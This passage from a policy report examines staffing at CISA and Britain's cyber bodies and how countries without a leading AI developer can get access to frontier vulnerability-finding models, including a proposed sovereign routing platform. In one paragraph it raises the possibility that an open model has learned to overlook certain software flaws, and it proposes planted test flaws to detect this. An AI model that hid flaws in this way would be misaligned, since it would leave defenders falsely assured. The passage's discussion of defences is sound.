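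### Vacancies and departures at the top

In November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. At his Senate hearing on 19 November, LoSapio promised to study the gaps the cuts had left and report back. He doubted that "more money means more security" but said he would ask for more money if his analysis showed a need (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He gave few details about staffing or priorities.

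He also denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on his nomination (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). A hold stops the Senate from approving a nominee quickly, but does not defeat the nomination. Nominations normally lapse when a Congress ends, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so the president may have to submit a new nomination to a less friendly majority.

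The law limits an acting CISA director to 210 days, though the count stops while a nomination is pending. In *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, Starks (2026) found support for Andersen in both parties, and a former department official thought morale had recovered under him. Mark Montgomery of FDD told Starks that a confirmed director would have more success arguing for CISA's priorities at the White House.

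CISA has lost specialists as well as leaders, and the post of chief AI officer was still empty in May 2026. On 23 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the head of vulnerability response, was leaving. That was about six weeks before federal agencies had to start meeting CISA's new patching deadlines. Her deputies may well manage, but they will have to enforce the most demanding patching rules CISA has issued without the person who helped oversee its tracking of flaws.

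### Pay and borrowed staff in Britain

Britain publishes much less about its cyber staff than the United States does. The NCSC opened with about 700 people, but outsiders cannot track its size as they can CISA's, because civil service statistics leave out the intelligence agencies. The National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security roles across government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. Departments blamed pay and slow recruitment.

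The NCSC borrows some expertise through Industry 100, a scheme that began in 2017. People from private companies work at the centre part-time, often between one day a month and one day a week, while their employers keep paying them. A telecoms engineer can tell the NCSC whether its draft advice would work on a real network, then return to work with a better idea of the threat. Permanent recruitment is harder because GCHQ's long vetting and its rule of employing only British citizens exclude many AI researchers.

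AISI, in a civilian department, pays more instead. In 2025 it advertised its most senior technical posts at £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance on top of a civil service salary. By then it had more than 100 technical staff. Leading AI developers can pay several times as much, so AISI relies partly on the appeal of the work and early access to models. AISI's experience shows that a government can recruit AI experts without matching private pay if it departs from its usual pay scale. But AISI is small and new, and giving thousands of civil servants the same allowance would cost far more.

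### Which work AI can do

| Work | What AI can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports of flaws | Remove duplicates and draft a first rating | Check samples and settle disputed cases |
| Testing systems and reviewing code | Search for ways in and repeat tests after each change | Agree limits with the owner, supervise the test and confirm the results |
| Working with operators | Prepare notes and draft instructions | Earn trust and persuade managers to act |
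| Deciding what to do in a crisis | Compare options quickly | Choose, and answer for the choice |

Alsawaf's work on Linux kernel flaws suggests that AI can take over much of the sorting. An agency can also stop some routine work. In September 2026, CISA ended its weekly lists of new flaws and shifted its effort to helping companies choose what to fix, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*.

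AI will change penetration testing more than it replaces it. The budget proposal would save $19.3 million by doing 240 fewer penetration tests, or about $80,000 per test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, but the range is a simulation, and nobody's treatment or water supply depended on it. At a real water company, someone has to agree which pumps are off limits, stop the test if a pump behaves oddly, and explain the findings to the manager who will pay for the repairs. If AI cut the staff time for each test from 15 days to three, the same team could do five times as many tests. Doing more tests is a better use of AI than cutting the programme by 60%, because far more organisations need a test than CISA has ever reached.

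Security researchers' trust in an agency depends on the particular people who work there. CISA's programme for warning organisations that ransomware criminals are already inside their networks relies on tips from these researchers. Greig (2026) notes in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that David Stern, the driving force behind the programme, was among those who left. Researchers who trusted Stern with tips may not send them to a shared inbox.

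AI could make such relationships more valuable, because criminals can now use it to imitate an official's voice cheaply. Suppose someone phones the Gatehouse hospital at two in the morning, says she works for a national cyber agency and asks the night manager to disconnect a server. A manager who has met the agency's local adviser can check by calling the adviser on a known number. A manager with no contact at the agency may waste an hour checking, or obey a criminal.

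### Whether a smaller agency is enough

Suppose 100 people work in one part of an agency. Of these, 40 do sorting and first analysis, 30 do testing and code review, and 30 work with operators and respond to attacks. If AI cuts the first kind of work by 90% and the second by half, 49 people can do what 100 did before. But if AI also doubles the number of flaws and attacks, the agency needs 98 people. Sixty of them would work with operators and respond to attacks, up from 30, but CISA's proposed budget cuts the field advisers who work with operators.

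Some arguments for a smaller agency don't depend on AI. Smalley reports that before the 2024 election Andersen argued that CISA had grown too fast and that many of its efforts had "resulted in absolutely nothing". An agency can drop work that achieves nothing, but the departures of 2025 and 2026 were a poor way to do this. Resignation offers and a shutdown tend to drive out people who can easily find another job, whether or not their work is useful.

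Headcount is also a poor measure of capability. The six intruder-hunters who resigned on one day were about 0.3% of CISA's staff, but if their team had 30 members, it lost a fifth of its people. Hiring six chemical inspectors would restore the headcount but wouldn't help hospitals after a break-in. Headcount figures also omit contractors. In September Andersen said that having "the right people in the right roles" mattered more to him in the short term than the overall target (Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026)).

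He is right, but outsiders cannot tell whether he is achieving it. In August House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the effects of the cuts, including changes in CISA's skills, locations and use of contractors. It would also help to know how long a victim waits for a response team, how many reports of flaws are more than a week old, and how many water companies can name their CISA adviser.

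### What the options would cost

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for scarce skills | Keeps experienced staff | Resentment and badly targeted bonuses |
| Secondments from industry | Current knowledge at little cost in salaries | Conflicts of interest |
| A reserve | Extra people in a crisis | Their employers may need them at the same time |
| Contractors | Can start quickly | High fees, and knowledge leaves with them |
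| Regional staff | Personal contact with small operators | Each adviser can reach only so many |

Paying 200 specialists an extra $60,000 a year would cost $12 million, about half of one percent of CISA's proposed budget and less than the $18 million that budget would cut from pay incentives. The law is not the main obstacle, since the Department of Homeland Security has had a special hiring system for cyber staff since 2021. That system began with a normal salary ceiling of $255,800 and allowed up to $332,100 in some expensive areas. But CISA has to choose carefully who gets more. In 2025 the department's inspector general found that CISA had paid retention bonuses to some people whose jobs had little to do with cybersecurity.

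A hundred people seconded for one day a week work as many hours as 20 full-time staff, but the agency has to vet and supervise all 100. It also has to stop secondees from security companies seeing unpublished flaws in rivals' products, so secondees are better suited to reviewing advice than to handling secret reports.

An agency could keep a reserve of former staff and private experts who train for a few days a year and join it in an emergency. Estonia has a volunteer cyber league of this kind. But if 300 of 500 reservists work for banks, hospitals and power companies, an attack on all three industries could leave only 200 available, because employers would need the other 300. A reserve should therefore include academics and retired staff as well as people from critical companies.

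Suppose a contractor costs $400,000 a year and an employee costs $220,000, including benefits. Hiring the contractor makes sense for a four-month rush of reports, at a cost of about $133,000. Over five years, though, the contractor would cost $900,000 more than the employee, and when the contract ended the agency would lose what the contractor had learned.

*Regional staff.* If each of the 71 advisers in the proposed cut works with 100 organisations a year, 7,100 organisations would lose their adviser. The new coordinators would replace some of that help, but most would be junior staff assisting a state's existing coordinator. Andersen names regional staff as a hiring priority and wants CISA's regional directors to form local groups of operators. Those groups need experienced advisers, so the cut would undermine his plan.

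CISA would gain most by keeping its regional advisers and paying enough to retain its best technical staff, since AI is a poor substitute for either. Contractors and reservists could then handle sudden increases in work. Congress could also help by guaranteeing that CISA's staff get paid on time during a shutdown. This would cost little, since they normally receive the money afterwards, and it would give them one less reason to leave.

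## What can countries without a leading AI developer do?

A fully staffed cyber agency in Berlin or Tokyo could still lack the best tools for finding software flaws, because a few American companies own the strongest models. Those companies decide which foreign agencies may use a restricted model, how early the agencies hear about it and what they pay. The US government can also overrule the companies, as it did in June 2026.

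Early warning was uneven from the start. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the Bank of England about Mythos Preview but gave the European Central Bank no equivalent briefing.

### What the agencies have said since April

Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, said in April that her agency had learned how Mythos Preview worked by talking to its developers but had not been able to test it. She thought that whether such a powerful tool would be sold openly had "profound implications for national and European security and sovereignty", according to longform.social, citing Politico. Before the model appeared, she had called it "unrealistic" for Germany to do everything itself in the short term. In heise online's *Digital dependency*, she says the state's task is to make it possible to use foreign products safely.

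A national cyber agency that can't run an AI model has to rely on what others publish about it. On 30 April, Vincent Strubel, the head of France's agency, ANSSI, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that ANSSI had no access to Mythos and was judging it from indirect accounts. He saw the model as a marked step along a predictable path and said other developers were already reaching comparable levels (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026)). He also thought a complete attack still required people to carry it out. That same month, AISI, which had access, saw the model complete a whole attack on a simulated network, though Strubel may have had real networks in mind.

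*Singapore.* The government told parliament on 5 May that it had no access to the model either, and that it did not assume it would always get new models early. "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves," the digital ministry said (MDDI (2026)). The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) was instead assessing the risk from published tests, intelligence about attackers and conversations with AI developers. The government was also building its own tools to avoid depending on any one supplier. CSA wrote to the boards of all critical infrastructure owners the same day, asking them to review their risks. Unlike Britain's NCSC, it can order those owners to act.

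Japan's government sought access to Mythos through Washington as well as through its developer. Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, said the prime minister's office and the White House needed to work together (Adnkronos, *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"*). In May the government adopted a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield (Sakamaki 2026, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*). It includes closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies, warnings to software makers and the development of Japan's own technology, according to a summary by the health ministry (MHLW).

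Japan's government and some of its financial institutions received access to Mythos in June. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed "the expanded access for like-minded nations", and the National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies on repairing flaws. According to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*, the government did not disclose whether companies outside finance had access, although Japan classes 15 industries as critical.

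ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited longest for access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic invited the European Commission to arrange access for the agency after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, but the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). Anthropic and the EU also had to agree how much access the company would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

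The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newer version 5.1. Nobody has published the terms of access.

OpenAI moved faster, offering the EU its cyber model in May, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By June, OpenAI had also announced partnerships with France, Germany, Japan and others, without naming the agencies involved (Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026)). Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI may therefore have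 had a comparable model even without access to Mythos.

OpenAI's usual terms for defenders are public, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes them. OpenAI vets users responsible for critical infrastructure and gives them a version of its model with fewer restrictions, so they can look for flaws and study malicious software. It still blocks some tasks, such as stealing passwords.

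### The 18 days in June

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The ban applied even to citizens of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, despite their countries' membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*.

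Anthropic restored access after 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A foreign agency has no say in defining those interests.

Strubel had warned the inquiry about this kind of "kill switch" six weeks earlier, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) had warned of it the previous October. France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an advisory council, said the June order had made the kill switch a reality. It still thought a large and lasting cut-off was unlikely for ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting.

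A defender with a second supplier would have suffered little damage. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and so did OpenAI's. On 22 June, while Mythos 5 was still blocked, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 (Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026)). But both companies are American, so one order could cover both.

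The order also accounts for little of ENISA's wait, since it lasted only 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer and the agency's first confirmed use of the model. Negotiating terms took up most of the rest. Other governments could shorten that stage by preparing a secure room, vetted staff and a draft agreement in advance.

### Tuncdogan's proposal for Britain

Aybars Tuncdogan, writing for RUSI, starts from the view that Britain needs the best foreign models but cannot safely depend on them. A supplier can change its policy, prices or safety rules, and its government can restrict exports. Defenders also have to give the model their source code and system plans, so the supplier's security, its staff and even a future merger become matters of British national security.

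He would therefore use foreign models for less sensitive work and keep secret code on British machines, where an open or British model would handle it. A platform under British control would choose the model for each task, record what was sent to each one and switch suppliers if one became unreliable. It could also divide the work so that no single company saw everything. Where possible, organisations would run the local models alongside the foreign ones and tell bodies such as the NCSC and AISI which flaws the local models missed.

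The choice of machine matters because encryption does not stop a cloud provider from reading the data it processes. Strubel told the inquiry that the provider has to hold the key to process encrypted data. He considers the technologies meant to avoid this neither reliable nor general enough yet. Source code that a model has to read is exposed in the same way.

### Two programs on the platform

Suppose a town council has a website for parking permits, and the army has a program that manages the encryption keys for its radios.

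The website's code is already public, so its owner labels it "ordinary". The platform removes any passwords and sends the code to the best American model. The model finds 20 possible flaws, staff confirm 12, and the council fixes them. The government pilot described in *When AI leaves the lab* worked on public code in much the same way.

Even here, the list of flaws is more sensitive than the code. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, so a record of the 12 flaws could be on an American server while the council was still repairing them. The French MP Patricia Lemoine made this point about Mythos and ENISA in June, when she asked her government what it would refuse to let a foreign model scan (Assemblée nationale's *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*). The risk is worth taking for a parking website if the council repairs the flaws quickly.

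The radio program is labelled "secret", so the platform sends it to an open model on a defence ministry server with no internet connection. The model finds six real flaws. To estimate how many it missed, staff also run the model on the parking website, where it finds nine of the 12 known flaws. If it also finds three quarters of the flaws in the radio program, there are about eight in total, so about two remain. Staff can then search by hand for the kinds of flaw the model tends to miss. The estimate is rough because radio software may use an old programming language that the model handles worse.

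Part of the secret program can still benefit from the American model. Suppose the program includes a free library that compresses files. The library is public, so the platform can send it abroad without the rest of the program, along with 50 unrelated libraries so that nobody can tell which one the army uses.

If the US government blocks the American model again, the platform sends the website to a second supplier or to the local model. The radio program's scan continues as before.

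The weak point of this approach is that officials can mislabel code. If one marks the radio program "ordinary" by mistake, the government cannot get it back from the supplier, so the platform should treat unlabelled code as secret. Programs that are harmless individually can also be sensitive in bulk, because the flaws of 500 council websites together show an attacker where a country is weakest. Dividing the programs among suppliers helps against a leak at one company, but less against a government that can demand data from every supplier.

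Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI developer Mistral, objects to any use of Mythos on the French army's code because he thinks the dependence would be nearly impossible to reverse. He told a parliamentary inquiry that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. Mensch sells a rival product, but Tuncdogan's platform would keep army code away from Mythos too. Running two models on the same ordinary code would also test his claim that other models could find the same flaws.

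### Open-weight models as a fallback

Once a ministry has downloaded an open-weight model, no foreign company or government can switch it off, but it will be some months behind the best models.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) in Japan reported that outside testers rated it very highly for an open model, although tests of its cyber abilities were still to come. Running GLM-5.2 offline stops it from sending secrets abroad, but it might still have learned to overlook certain software flaws, and testers could miss this. Strubel says that no method can yet give an AI system security guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software. When a model behaves oddly, investigators often can't tell whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction.

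An agency can reduce this risk by planting known flaws in test code and by comparing models from different countries. It should treat a clean result from any one model as weak evidence that secret code is safe.

Countries could also build their own models. The British company Cosine plans to train one, called Lumen Sovereign, on a public supercomputer with computing time from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme (City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*). Cosine's existing models handle old programming languages such as COBOL and Ada, which much defence and banking software still uses (The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*). That could make a weaker model more useful than its general scores suggest. But Cosine had raised only $8 million from investors, and Tuncdogan himself thinks Britain cannot compete with the largest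 developers in every area.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey also advise against trying to build a British frontier model. They propose running frontier AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch". French rules for sensitive cloud services already work somewhat like this. A European company runs the foreign technology, and the foreign supplier cannot access the data or stop the service. Strubel warned that a long loss of updates would still be serious. Running a restricted American model this way would first require its developer to let a copy leave the developer's own servers, where the model is easier to protect from theft.

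### Buying access or pooling it

Buying access is the quickest option for a country whose agencies the developers trust. AISI's tests showed that the computing is cheap at present. Price matters more in the long run because, as Strubel told the inquiry, a customer with only one possible supplier has to accept any price increase. An agency that regularly tests a second model can bargain over price.

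A small country without its own agreement might pay a security company to look for flaws instead. OpenAI lets approved security companies use its models in services for their customers, so a water company in Estonia could in principle hire one. This still depends on American permission, and the security company would also learn about the flaws.

Small members have more influence when they act together through the EU than when they act alone. Strubel told the National Assembly's defence committee in May that digital self-sufficiency was an illusion and that Europe's single market was the right scale for managing dependence on foreign technology (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026)). ENISA's access to Mythos in September is some evidence for this, but Japan got it about three months earlier by negotiating alone, so the EU's size did not make it fast. Each country would also still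 need its own arrangements for secret code, since France, for example, would not send its army's radio program to ENISA.

A country with access to a leading model can share test results and warnings with 20 allies without giving any of them the model. AISI's published tests helped agencies that could not run Mythos, and Singapore worked with partners who had the model to understand what it could do. In December the NCSC learned about the cryptographic weaknesses from its American partner. But the partner chooses what to share, and a warning about widely used software won't help protect a program that only one country uses.

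### What a delay costs

After Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find flaws in Firefox, users in Singapore received the same fixes as Americans, whether or not their government had the model. Late access therefore leaves a country most exposed in software that foreigners have no reason to scan, such as its tax system or a records program that only its own hospitals use.

Suppose a new model can find a flaw in such a records program. Writing and installing the patch takes 65 days, as with Gatehouse. Criminals can download an equally good open model on day 150.

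| When the country's agency gets a capable model | Repair complete | Compared with criminals' access |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, with the first partners | Day 65 | 85 days before |
| Day 100, after long negotiations | Day 165 | 15 days after |
| Day 150, by downloading the open model | Day 215 | 65 days after |

Attackers with stolen or illicitly resold access to the best models could start before day 150. Sven Herpig of the think tank interface told France24 that defenders had the advantage "for now" because only they had access (interface's *Claude Mythos' impact on Cybersecurity*).

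But each day cut from repair time makes up for a day of late access. If the maker and the hospitals cut their repair time from 65 days to 30, the agency that waited until day 100 would finish on day 130, 20 days before the criminals could start. The agency that waited for the open model would cut its exposure roughly in half, to 30 days. A government can work on repair times without asking Washington or a developer for anything. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank made a similar point to banks in the spring, saying that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," Raconteur reports.

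### Whether a small state could run the platform

The platform needs far less computing than training a model. Suppose it requires two servers that can run a large open model, at €500,000 each, and eight staff to build the system, compare models and check findings, at €120,000 a year each. Over three years, the servers would cost €1 million and the staff €2.9 million. Most governments could afford this, but the eight people would be harder to spare, since they would make up about 1% of ANSSI's 660 staff but 13% of an agency with 60.

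Checking the results would take even more people. ANSSI can do about 50 audits a year, but France has around 300 operators of vital importance and thousands of systems. Cheap scanning could easily produce more findings than a small agency can confirm. Strubel told the defence committee that fixing reported flaws was harder than identifying them.

Small states could share the work that involves no secrets. Suppose six of the eight jobs involve writing the switching software and comparing models on public code. If five countries shared those six people, each would need only about three people, including two of its own to handle secret code on its own servers. ANSSI already publishes many of the tools it builds as open source, so the shared software could start as open source too.

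A country too small even for that could keep its secret code away from outside AI models, buy scans of its ordinary systems from two suppliers, and have its own staff work on repairs.
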